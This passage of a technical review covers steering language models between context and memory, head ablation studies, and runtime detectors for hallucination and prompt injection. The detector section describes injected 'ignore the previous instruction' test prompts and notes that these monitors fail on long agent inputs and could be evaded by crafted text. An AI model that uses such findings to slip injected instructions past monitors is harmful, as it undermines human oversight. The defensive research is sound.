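| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

With longer text, the effect reversed for two of the four heads, so removing them would make the model follow its prompt less instead of more.

Removing several useful heads together also raised the probability of the true answer less than expected. With a false paragraph in the prompt, that probability was 0.03 with no intervention, 0.12 after one, 0.24 after three, and only 0.14 after ten. Changing an early head alters the input to later ones, which may then behave differently.

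Li, Chen and Tong select only heads that help with every type of conflict, then run the model twice. The first run records the normal outputs of those heads, and the second adds scaled copies of those outputs. This method usually worked better than removing heads.

### One number for choosing the source

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a single direction that controls whether a model answers from the context or from its prior knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on prompts that contain a false claim, then an instruction either to ignore the context or to use only the context, and then a question about the claim.

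The researchers found that patching attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 between prompts with opposite instructions could switch the model's choice. They then trained a unit-length direction *u* in layer 16. During training, they replaced the activation's component along *u* with its value from the prompt with the opposite instruction, and adjusted *u* until this replacement changed the answer.

To steer the model without any instruction, they set that component to a fixed value *c*:

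h′ = h + (c − u · h) · u

The intervention sets the vector's component along *u* to *c*, whatever its previous value, and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. In the experiments, *c* was 6 to steer the model toward the context and −6 to steer it toward memory.

A question counted as correct only if the model gave the right answer in both settings, so a model that always follows its prompt scores zero. The fine-tuned model scored 83% with steering and 95% with written instructions. The instruction-tuned model without the extra fine-tuning scored 73% when steered with the same direction, well above its score with written instructions. This is good evidence that the direction existed, at least in part, before the extra fine-tuning.

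The base model scored 0% with steering alone. With steering and ten worked examples in the prompt, it scored higher than the steered fine-tuned model. The direction seems to affect which source the model uses only once the model is already set up to answer the question. Steering also worked better when the model could copy the answer from the prompt than when it had to reason from the false fact.

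Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They propose that one such direction is fundamental to how language models choose between context and memory.

### How much steering gains, and what it costs

To make models follow passages that contradict their memory, Anand and colleagues added twice their combined direction to every token of the reply. They built the direction from 1,501 examples and tested it on questions about a single false fact, and on questions requiring several steps with one or more false facts. They also tried a prompt that attributes the passage to a speaker, Bob, and asks for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The table shows the percentage of replies that gave the passage's answer:

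| Model and questions | Neither | Steering | Bob prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, single fact | 35.3 | 70.9 | 70.4 | 77.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, several steps, one false | 30.2 | 54.5 | 36.9 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, several steps, several false | 12.5 | 53.3 | 30.0 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, single fact | 47.3 | 65.9 | 64.0 | 74.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, several steps, one false | 37.1 | 47.3 | 52.1 | 54.5 |
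| Llama-3.1-70B, several steps, several false | 28.8 | 40.9 | 50.6 | 53.4 |

Steering and changing the prompt each doubled the rate for single facts in the smaller model. On questions with several steps, the smaller model did worse with both methods together than with steering alone. The larger model did better with the Bob prompt than with steering.

A higher score here can mean a less truthful reply. Given a passage stating that France's official language is Irish, the unsteered Llama-3.1-8B replied that it is actually French. With steering, it answered Irish. The scoring also excluded replies that explicitly denied the false answer, so part of the gain comes from suppressing corrections. The average reply fell from 31.2 to 15.6 tokens, which is consistent with the model leaving out corrections.

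Stronger steering made the replies worse. When Anand and colleagues raised the multiplier from 2 to 4, the share of replies giving the passage's answer fell from 70.8% to 24.3%, and 52.9% of replies became visibly repetitive. Some questions would benefit from a multiplier above 2, but the multiplier has to be the same for every question.

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, tried a more selective edit. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands, each ideally with one meaning. The experimenters selected features whose activity best predicted whether the model would answer from its context or its memory. They then edited the residual stream:

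h′ = h + α · (features added for the wanted source − features removed for the other)

For each prompt, they removed no more of a feature than was present and added no more than was needed to reach its typical level. The table gives the percentage of answers from the wanted source for Llama-3-8B on two sets of questions with false passages:

| Questions and wanted source | No steering | Earlier vector method (ActAdd) | Autoencoder features |
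|---|---|---|---|
| NQSwap, memory | 26.6 | 37.9 | 47.5 |
| NQSwap, context | 42.7 | 51.9 | 77.7 |
| Macnoise, memory | 19.0 | 26.2 | 30.7 |
| Macnoise, context | 69.4 | 73.0 | 92.2 |

Steering towards memory worked less well than steering towards the context, and even the best method produced the remembered answer less than half the time. This matters for distraction, where the aim is usually to stop the prompt from displacing information the model already has in memory.

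Zhao and colleagues also steered the model towards the source it would have used anyway. Their method preserved most of the model's original answers, about as well as worked examples in the prompt did, while the other steering methods changed more of them. But when they only removed the unwanted features, without adding the wanted ones, accuracy fell to zero for both sources. The removed features therefore can't only control the use of one source, because removing them should then have left the other usable.

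Later work has improved the selection of features without making it fully reliable. *CorrSteer* (2025) selects features that correlate with good outcomes, then amplifies them to test whether they cause those outcomes. It argues that features chosen from the tokens of the context do not directly capture what the model does while generating. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that features labelled with human-made datasets steer much better than earlier results suggested, but still not quite as well as prompting on AxBench, a general test of steering.

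### Following the context or ignoring a distractor

A direction that makes a model follow its context may not prevent distraction, and the two aims can conflict. If the prompt states that Germany's capital is Munich, a context direction should make "Munich" more likely, and a memory direction should make "Berlin" more likely. If the prompt only mentions computers, it contains no answer to promote, so strengthening its influence might have no effect or might make "Computers" more likely. A memory direction might preserve the answer "Berlin", but it could also make the model disregard a document containing facts it never learned in training.

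The results above don't show which of these happens, because they come from prompts that contradict what the model remembers about the question's subject. Li, Chen and Tong describe one of their two settings as covering "irrelevant or potentially misleading" context, but the misleading statements in their datasets also concern the question's subject.

*CoDA* (2026) encourages copying by strengthening the information that attention heads carry from reliable evidence in the prompt. The paper reports more faithful answers and robustness to long, noisy contexts. That robustness must depend on distinguishing evidence from noise, because strengthening the information carried from a distractor would increase contextual entrainment.

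A direction for resisting distraction would have to separate relevant from irrelevant text, rather than context from the model's memory. Experimenters could build one by comparing prompts that contain helpful context with prompts that contain distractors of the same length. To be useful, it would have to restore the correct answers that a model gives without distractors, while preserving answers that depend on helpful context.

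### Swapping natural values instead of adding a push

All these methods insert values chosen by an experimenter, so they don't show whether an unedited model uses the same directions. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) tested this by changing how authoritative a false claim sounds. They paired a prompt stating that the grass is "definitely purple" with one calling this an unverified rumour. They ended both prompts by asking for the colour of grass, then compared the logits of twelve colours.

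The authority direction *s* at each layer is the mean activation for high-authority prompts minus the mean for low-authority prompts, scaled to length 1. The claim was true in all of these prompts, so that the direction would not simply distinguish answers based on the context from answers based on memory.

Ordinary steering had a large effect on how often Qwen2.5-7B answered from the context. Adding four times the original difference to low-authority prompts raised the share of such answers from 14% to 76%, and subtracting three times the difference from high-authority prompts lowered it from 90% to 6%. A random vector of equal length had a much smaller effect. Directions built from other cues, such as the credibility of the source or a stated consensus, also steered the model on colour questions.

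For the stricter test, Shih and colleagues took each activation's component along the authority direction, z = s · h, and exchanged it between the two prompts of a pair. A low-authority prompt received the high-authority value:

h′_L = h_L + (z_H − z_L) · s

They also made the reverse exchange. Both values came from unedited runs, so the size of the change was one that the model itself had produced. They repeated the exchange at eight layers and measured:

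gap closure = [(p_L←H − p_L) + (p_H − p_H←L)] ÷ (p_H − p_L)

Here p_H and p_L are the shares of answers taken from the context, measured before the exchange, and the arrows mark the same shares after it. Gap closure was 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B, all instruction-tuned.

If the authority direction accounted for the whole effect, the closure would be 200% rather than 100%, because the formula adds the effects of two exchanges. Suppose the shares are 90% and 14%, a gap of 76 points. If the exchange lowers the first to 64% and raises the second to 40%, the gap shrinks to 24 points and the closure is 68%. A full effect would swap the two shares, giving 200%. On average, then, a single exchange reproduced about 34% of the authority effect in Qwen, 28% in Llama and 15% in OLMo.

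Exchanging the two prompts' values along random directions did almost nothing, but those values differ very little to begin with. Shih and colleagues therefore added controls that follow the natural variation of the activations but exclude the authority direction. In Qwen, the authority direction had seven times the effect of the strongest such control. In Llama, it had 2.9 times the effect of the strongest control of one kind but only 1.2 times that of the strongest control of another. In OLMo, its advantage over the second kind was marginal. The evidence that the authority direction has a special role is therefore strong only for Qwen.

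Even in Qwen, much of the effect passes through other directions. On new subjects, an exchange along the authority direction alone reproduced 32.6% of the effect. Adding a second direction, built from the false-claim prompts, raised this to 69.1%, and using four directions raised it to 83.6%. But two directions built after shuffling the authority labels did at least as well in all 99 attempts. The added directions affect the choice but aren't specific to authority. They may represent which of the two answers the model chooses rather than why it chooses it.

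### A direction from another task

A general mechanism for weighing authority should also work for other kinds of question. Shih and colleagues built a second task about what objects are made of and compared directions from the two tasks in Qwen. The values exchanged always came from the task being tested. The table gives the gap closure in percent:

| Questions tested | Direction from the same task | Direction from the other task |
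|---|---|---|
| Materials | 57 | 9 |
| Colours | 74 | 21 |

The colour direction did only slightly better on materials than the best control, which closed 4% of the gap. The material direction clearly beat its controls on colours but was much weaker than the colour direction. The colour direction may have had an advantage on colours because that test reused subjects from which the experimenters had built it.

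Shih and colleagues then kept the material directions and inserted values measured on colour prompts. These values closed 68% of the gap when rescaled to match the material task and 76% without rescaling. They conclude that authority values can influence choices across tasks even when the directions transfer poorly.

The tasks need less in common for this second kind of transfer than one might expect. Averages worked as well as values from individual prompts, so the colour task only had to supply one high and one low number for each layer. The material task supplied the direction, which determines how those numbers affect the answer.

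### Information that a model represents but hardly uses

A third test used facts about countries and US states. Shih and colleagues took a direction from one set of facts and used it to separate high- from low-authority prompts in the other. They measured the separation by AUROC, the probability that a random high-authority prompt scores above a random low-authority one. The AUROC was between 0.995 and 1.000 in all 28 layers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

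Yet swapping values along these directions in a single layer barely changed the answers. The largest effect was 0.014 on country questions and 0.038 on state questions, while rewording the claim had shifted the share of answers taken from the context by 0.454 and 0.492.

The contrast with the colour results is partly due to the method, because the colour exchanges covered eight layers, and exchanging a single layer had a smaller effect for colours too. Changing the prompt provides cleaner evidence. Adding redundant statements, such as that each country is itself, reduced the effect of authority to 0.120 for countries and 0.065 for states. The directions still separated high from low authority almost perfectly, so the model still represented how authoritative a claim was, but its answers depended on this much less. Irrelevant padding produced a similar drop, so distractor context can apparently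 weaken the link between what a model represents and what it answers.

A simplified calculation shows how decoding, steering and natural use can come apart. Suppose that a later layer favours one answer over another in proportion to *w · h*, where *w* is fixed by training:

- **Decoding** depends on the difference z_H − z_L compared with the spread of *z* within each group. It does not depend on *w*.
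- **Steering** with a push of length *a* changes the margin by a · (w · s).
- **Natural use** changes the margin by (z_H − z_L) · (w · s).

If the two groups differ by 2 along *s* with a spread of 0.2, decoding is almost perfect. But if *w · s* is 0.1, this natural difference changes the margin by only 0.2. Adding a push of length 40 along *s* changes the margin by 4, which may well reverse the answer. The direction can then be used both to decode and to steer the behaviour, even though it contributes little to the unedited model's choice.

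*ContextFocus* shows that adding a direction to a model's activations can control its use of context. Minder and colleagues come closer to showing that a model uses such a direction without intervention, because they trained theirs by exchanging activations between real prompts. But those prompts explicitly told a fine-tuned model whether to use context or memory, so the direction may matter less when a prompt gives no such instruction.

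Other research from 2026 points to similar limits. Shih and colleagues cite work by Basu and colleagues in which mechanistic methods could not correct a language model's errors, even though the model's internal representations were near-perfect. They also cite work by Joshi, Opiełka and others on representations that fail to transfer between tasks or prompt formats. So a clear internal signal of irrelevant text could help researchers build a detector without giving them a way to prevent the errors that such text causes.

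## What models lose when context-reading heads are removed

A model that ignores everything in its prompt except the question avoids distraction, but it can't use a document or learn from worked examples. Some of the heads that researchers might remove to prevent distraction probably help with these tasks too. Several studies that removed heads with a known use show how large the losses can be.

### Induction heads and worked examples

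Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked the heads by prefix matching on repeated random tokens and removed the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 heads in Llama). They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over 500 long samples of ordinary English. As a control, they removed equal numbers of random heads from the same layers.

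The models had to classify sequences after seeing labelled examples. In one task, the label "Foo" marks repeating letters such as P L P L, and "Bar" marks random letters. In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". The table gives accuracy in percent. Guessing would give 50% with two labels and 25% with four:

| Task | Model | All heads on | 1% induction heads off | 1% random heads off | 3% induction heads off | 3% random heads off |
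|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, 10 examples | Llama | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Letters, 10 examples | InternLM2 | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| Word pairs, two labels, 10 examples | Llama | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Word pairs, two labels, 10 examples | InternLM2 | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| Word pairs, four labels, 20 examples | Llama | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
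| Word pairs, four labels, 20 examples | InternLM2 | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing about ten context-reading heads, out of 1,024 in Llama, lowered its score on the letter task by 31.6 points, while removing random heads lowered it by 5.4. Crosbie and Shutova also tried keeping the context-reading heads but blocking their induction pattern, in which the heads attend to tokens that followed similar tokens earlier. This lowered the score by 26.0 points, so most of the damage came from losing that pattern.

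On ordinary language tasks, removing context-reading heads reduced how much examples in the prompt helped. When Llama had to judge whether a sentence expresses an opinion, removing 1% of heads barely changed its accuracy without examples (52.6% before, 52.7% after) but lowered its accuracy with ten examples from 74.7% to 60.7%. The benefit of the examples fell from 22.1 points to 8.0. For judging film reviews, the reported reduction in benefit was 113%, but this is a small change in points because ten examples had raised accuracy by only 2.2 points. When the reviews were labeled "Foo" and "Bar", which the model can learn only from the prompt, removing context-reading heads lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 70.7%, while removing random heads lowered it to 93.0%.

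### Heads that represent the task

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) concluded that induction heads contribute little to in-context learning and function-vector heads contribute much more. To find function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples. They then substituted this average for the head's output on prompts with shuffled answers and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. A head scores highly if its average output carries information about the task that the shuffled examples no longer provide.

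Researchers removed between 1% and 20% of the heads in 12 models, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on 19 tasks with ten examples each. They used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average, and removed random heads as a control. When they removed induction heads, they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. Removing function-vector heads substantially lowered accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

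Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier work credited induction heads:

- **Measure.** Olsson and colleagues judged learning by the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, not by accuracy on tasks. On this measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters.
- **Overlap.** Heads with a high score of one kind tend to have a fairly high score of the other. Without the exclusion step, removing induction heads did lower accuracy more than removing random heads.
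- **Size.** In the smallest model, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally, and the gap grew in larger models.

Crosbie and Shutova also measured accuracy after worked examples, and their models were larger, so neither the measure nor model size can explain the disagreement. Some of the heads they removed may also have been function-vector heads, which they did not exclude, and this overlap may explain part of it. But in seven of the twelve models that Yin and Steinhardt tested, no head was in the top 2% for both scores, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. That seems too little to account for a loss of more than 30 points.

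The tasks are a more likely explanation. In Crosbie and Shutova's classification tasks, the correct label is usually somewhere in the examples, so a head that finds a similar example can copy its label. Yin and Steinhardt used questions whose correct answer does not appear in the prompt. *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry* (2025) provides some support for this explanation. It reports that removing induction heads normally hurts performance more than removing previous-token heads, but that the order reverses when no example shares the new item's label. Repeating the exclusion experiment on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks would test the explanation directly.

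An intervention meant to reduce distraction could damage one kind of learning while leaving another intact. When Zheng and Shi removed shared entrainment heads, the largest loss was on made-up labels, which suggests this may happen. Tasks also differ in which function-vector heads they use. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that nearly all the models it tested used different heads for recalling stored facts and for understanding a supplied text.

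### Retrieval heads and facts in long texts

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy facts out of long texts. They hid a sentence, called the needle, in 1,000 to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked the model about it. One needle recommended a sandwich in Dolores Park as San Francisco's best sunny-day activity. As the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if its largest attention weight is on a token in the needle and the model is writing that same token:

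retrieval score = needle tokens copied by the head ÷ all tokens in the needle

Wu and colleagues scored each head by the fraction of the needle's tokens it copied, so a head that copied nine tokens of a ten-token needle scored 0.9. They averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and set the threshold for a retrieval head at 0.1. In models from four families, only 3–6% of heads passed it.

Disabling the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score on the needle test below 50 out of 100. Disabling random heads had a much weaker effect. With only the strongest retrieval heads disabled, models often gave part of the answer, such as mentioning the sandwich but not the park. With more disabled, they invented answers, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

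Disabling retrieval heads also hurt Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on more realistic tasks. On questions about recent news articles, it lowered the F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% in the milder case and 23.1% in the more severe one. It also clearly harmed step-by-step reasoning on tests that included school mathematics, because the model missed information in the question, which it has to reread as it writes each step. Answers without written reasoning hardly changed, but a model of this size probably gets few of the mathematics problems right without working through them, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

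The copying score misses heads that help a model infer an answer from the text. To answer "Yuki", for instance, a head may have to read the words "Eiffel Tower" and write a vector that points towards the name. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, therefore scored heads by what they write. For a needle of *n* tokens in a text of *N* tokens, with φⱼ for the head's direct logit attribution to the correct answer from position *j*:

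score = Σ φⱼ (needle) − n ÷ (N − n) · Σ φⱼ (all other positions)

A head that supports the answer equally from every position scores zero. Disabling a head meant replacing its query with an average query, so that where it read no longer depended on the question.

Researchers tested six models from three families on NoLiMa, a needle test in which the question and the needle share few words. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the top 50 context-reading heads lowered the score from 0.401 to 0.000, while disabling 50 heads chosen by the copying score lowered it to 0.292. Disabling random heads left it between 0.358 and 0.402. Disabling the same 50 context-reading heads also lowered accuracy on two other long-text tests, from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which requires tracking objects through a story. In the Gemma-3 and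 OLMo-3.1 models, however, disabling the heads chosen by the copying score lowered MuSiQue accuracy more.

These heads were chosen because they support the correct answer, so it is less surprising that removing them hurts performance. To test whether this explains the collapse, Gema and colleagues disabled heads that strongly support the answer from positions outside the needle. Performance stayed close to normal, so support for the answer alone does not explain the collapse.

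The models could still recall well-known facts and do simple arithmetic with the top heads disabled, which Gema and colleagues take as evidence that these heads are specific to retrieval. But the questions were short, so the results don't show whether the altered models could still recall a fact with thousands of irrelevant tokens in front of the question. An intervention against distraction has to preserve that ability.

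### What replaces the missing output

Removing a head means replacing its output with another value, which can itself cause damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two effects. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the insertion of a value that distorts the computation in later layers, either because it resembles the output for a different prompt or because it conflicts with the rest of the residual stream.

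To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant *a* that does the least damage:

a* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of L(predictions with *a* inserted, original predictions)

L measures how far the two sets of predictions differ. Neither zero nor *a\** contains any information about the prompt, so inserting either one removes all the prompt information the component carried. Any additional damage from inserting zero must therefore come from spoofing.

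They tested GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about John and Mary in the copy-suppression study. The table compares the best constant with three common replacements. The last column shows how well each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from a more careful test, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names:

| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of the damage from this replacement (median component) | Agreement in ranking |
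|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Average output | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Output from another prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation came from the inserted zero rather than the missing information. The choice of replacement value also changed which components looked important. The best constant replacement agreed most closely with the careful test, at 0.907.

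Replacing a head's output with its average can reduce accuracy more than replacing it with zeros. Llama scored 69.4% on the word pairs with two labels when Crosbie and Shutova replaced the outputs of 3% of its induction heads with averages, and 79.2% when they used zeros. This may be because their averages came from ordinary English passages, which look nothing like a list of labelled word pairs. Li and Janson took their averages from the task they were testing.

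The searches that found entrainment heads set the heads' outputs to zero and rewarded a larger margin. Such a search could select a head because replacing its output with zero favours the correct answer, even if the head never carried anything from the distractor. That could explain part of the overshoot in those experiments, and the zeros could also cause part of the accuracy loss on bare questions. Repeating the tests with the heads' average outputs on similar prompts, instead of zeros, would show how much of each effect the zeros cause.

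### Compensation and redundancy

The loss after removing a component can understate what the component normally contributes, even with a good replacement value. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had a 7-billion-parameter model complete 1,209 factual statements. They removed one layer's attention output at a time by replacing it with the corresponding output from other prompts, then measured how the direct contributions of later layers changed.

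When an attention layer was removed, later layers partly made up for the loss. Another attention layer sometimes contributed more to the logit of the model's preferred token. Some late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less when earlier layers had raised it less. Compensation was strongest for the middle layers, where these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a middle layer contributed 2.0 to a token's logit, removing it would lower the logit by only about 0.6. These figures are for whole attention layers and may not apply to single heads, although McDougall and colleagues found compensation among individual heads in GPT-2 Small.

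Removing a head may have little effect because other components change what they do to compensate, or because several heads were already doing the same job. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found the second case in a two-layer model trained to match images of handwritten characters with labels given in the prompt. The complete model was almost always right. Removing its strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points, and removing any other head lowered it by almost nothing. These small drops don't show that the heads were unimportant, because the strongest head reached 98% accuracy when every other second-layer head was removed.

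Removing heads in groups can reveal redundancy. In the Llama results on word pairs with two labels, removing 1% of heads lowered performance by 3.2 points, while removing 3% lowered it by 30.0, about nine times as much. The first ten heads mattered, but when only those were removed, the remaining induction heads could probably still perform most of the same function.

Removing retrieval heads can look harmless on an easy test. If the prompt contains one short passage with the answer, a few weak retrieval heads among the remaining ones may be enough to find it, but they may fail when the passage is one of ten.

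### A fair test of selective removal

Testing whether an intervention is selective requires the same questions under four conditions, with A for accuracy:

- **A₀**: no added text
- **A_H**: helpful context
- **A_D**: distractor context
- **A_HD**: both in the same prompt

The intervention should raise A_D towards A₀ and A_HD towards A_H, while leaving A₀ and A_H unchanged. The mixed condition (A_HD) is essential because only there must the model use one part of the added text and disregard another. The order of the two texts should vary, since a model may favour whichever comes last.

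Some questions should be answerable from the model's memory, and others only from the helpful text. Without the second group, an intervention that made the model ignore all added text would pass. Some distractors should also suggest the correct answer, because Hong and colleagues found that masking entrainment heads could make models avoid whatever a distractor suggested.

The control experiment removes the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, and repeats this with several random sets. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) used this control when it removed retrieval heads from Qwen and Gemma models, and also tested the heads on inputs that were not used to select them. Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros in one run and with their averages in another would show whether the result depends on the replacement value. Counting how many answers change from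 wrong to right and from right to wrong would reveal damage that is not visible in average accuracy.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a model can answer 120 of 200 questions from memory, and the other 80 only from a supplied document. A researcher finds 20 heads whose removal seems to prevent distraction, and measures accuracy in percent:

| Added text | All heads on | Selected heads off | Random heads off |
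|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 59 | 60 |
| Helpful | 95 | 90 | 94 |
| Distractor | 45 | 58 | 46 |
| Helpful and distractor | 85 | 62 | 84 |

With 200 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of up to about 3.5 points, so the one-point differences could easily be chance. Testing only bare questions and distractors would suggest that the intervention recovered 13 of the 15 lost points, or 87%, with no clear side effects. Adding a test with helpful text alone would show a modest five-point drop in accuracy.

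With both the document and the distractor in the prompt, accuracy falls by 23 points, almost to the level without any text. Suppose the model correctly answered 112 of the 120 familiar questions and 58 of the 80 unfamiliar ones in this condition before the intervention, and 117 and 7 afterwards. In that case, it now avoids the distractor's influence by answering from memory, and it barely uses the document. The selected heads were helping it find the right passage. The remaining heads are enough when the prompt contains one passage, but not when it contains two.

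Whether removing the heads is worthwhile depends on how often the prompt contains helpful text. For a search system in which 80% of prompts contain both helpful text and a distractor and 20% contain only a distractor, removing the heads would lower accuracy from 77.0% to 61.2%. Removal would raise accuracy only if fewer than about 36% of prompts contained helpful text. Switching the heads off only when the prompt contains nothing helpful would raise accuracy to 79.6%, but the system would first have to recognise those prompts.

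## Detecting a distractor's influence while the model runs

Niu and colleagues suggested that monitoring a model's internal mechanisms while it answers from retrieved documents could help against distraction, but they did not build a monitor. Most existing detectors come from research on the related problems of hallucination (here, statements that the supplied documents do not support) and prompt injection (instructions that someone hides in text the model will read). None of these detectors monitors entrainment heads or intrusion heads.

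A monitor could report that irrelevant text is present, that the model attends to it, or that it changed the answer. A separate program can judge whether irrelevant text is present without access to the model's internals. The model's attention weights show how much it attends to the text, but not whether the text changed the answer. For example, a model can attend heavily to a sentence about computers and still answer "Berlin", as it would have without the sentence. Measuring the text's influence requires comparing a run with the text to a run without it, so a detector with access to only one run can at best predict that influence.

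### Attention to the supplied text

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compared each head's attention to the supplied text with its attention to the words the model had already written:

lookback ratio = A(context) ÷ (A(context) + A(new))

Here A is the average attention weight per token, so the ratio differs from the share of attention on the context. If 1,000 context tokens receive 60% of a head's attention and 50 new tokens receive the other 40%, the averages are 0.0006 and 0.008, and the ratio is 0.07.

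The experimenters averaged the ratios over a stretch of the answer, which gave one number for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then trained a linear classifier to separate supported from unsupported stretches. The data came from 1,000 news summaries and answers to 2,655 questions, with unsupported parts marked by GPT-4o. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) next to that of a classifier trained on the activations in layer 28:

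| Classifier's input | Marked stretches, same task | Marked stretches, new task | 8-token windows, same task | 8-token windows, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.89–0.91 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.85–0.87 | 0.66 |
| Activations | 0.83–0.91 | 0.84–0.85 | 0.95–0.97 | 0.58–0.59 |

The results for fixed windows are more realistic because a live monitor isn't given the start and end of an unsupported statement. Both classifiers did poorly on a new task.

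A classifier trained on one model also doesn't transfer to another, because heads in the same position function differently. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared the lookback ratios of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For the same unsupported token, the correlation between heads in matching positions was 0.04. The paper's detector treats the attention maps as a graph of tokens and largely disregards how the heads are numbered. In tests covering 16 models and six datasets, it beat the best alternative by up to 14 AUROC points on models left out of its training, and added less than 8% overhead to generating an answer. It was designed to detect hallucinations and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce forbidden content.

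### Attention to the user's instruction

An injected instruction resembles a distractor in that it gives no evidence about the answer, but it also asks the model to do something. Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, found that certain heads attend less to the user's instruction when the data contain an injected one. Their detector works as follows:

1. The experimenters run the model on 30 harmless sentences, and again on the same sentences with an added order to ignore the previous instruction.
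2. They keep the heads whose attention to the user's instruction clearly differs between the two sets. The averages must be more than four standard deviations of each set apart, added together. In Llama-3-8B, only 0.3% of heads qualify, or about three.
3. For a new prompt, they average these heads' attention from the last token to the user's instruction. A low average signals an attack.

The AUROC was between 0.97 and 1.00 on two datasets for five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The method needs no extra run because the model already computes these attention weights.

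Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, retested it on the same five models. They confirmed an average of 0.97 on short prompts but found 0.57 on AgentDojo, where software agents read long outputs from other programs. The scores of harmless and attacked prompts largely overlapped on AgentDojo. That test had only 51 samples, so its exact figures are uncertain.

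AttnDA, a replacement for Attention Tracker, weights every attention head by how well it separates harmless from attacked prompts, including heads whose attention to the instruction rises during an attack. When trained on AgentDojo, it scored 0.94 on new AgentDojo samples, compared with 0.62 for Attention Tracker trained on the same data. When trained on any of the other datasets, it scored only 0.62–0.65 on AgentDojo. Both methods raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 2,048 tokens, because the software stored every attention map in full. They need only the last token's row, so a better implementation could avoid most of this increase. Someone who controls the added text may also be able to write it so that such detectors miss it.

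### Copying heads and MLPs

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, combined a measure of how much the model uses its documents with a measure of how much it adds from memory. For each token of the answer:

1. They take the 10% of document tokens to which a head attends most and average those tokens' final-layer vectors. The cosine similarity between this average and the answer token's own final-layer vector is the context score.
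2. They apply the logit lens before and after an MLP. The distance between the two sets of next-token probabilities is the memory score.
3. They add up the memory scores of selected late MLPs and subtract the context scores of selected copying heads, with a fitted weight for each group. A high result signals a hallucination.

The method's AUROC was 0.73–0.82 for three Llama models on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers that people checked against the documents. Sun and colleagues report that the method took about as long as the fastest alternatives.

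Much of this score may reflect the type of task. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* that RAGTruth mixes three tasks. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its responses when turning structured data into text, compared with 52% when answering questions and 46% when summarizing. A rule that flagged every data-to-text response and no others scored 0.71, almost as high as ReDeEP's 0.73. Within the three tasks, ReDeEP scored 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58. With settings tuned on RAGTruth, it scored 0.50 on a second dataset, Dolly, which is no better than chance.

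Later work keeps the approach, but some of it criticises the measurements. *InterpDetect* (2025) builds on the two scores. *LUMINA* (2025) objects that someone has to select the heads and layers, and that nobody had shown that the scores measure how much the model actually uses the documents or its memory. *FACTUM* (2026) adds that the logit lens is an unreliable way to read the residual stream.

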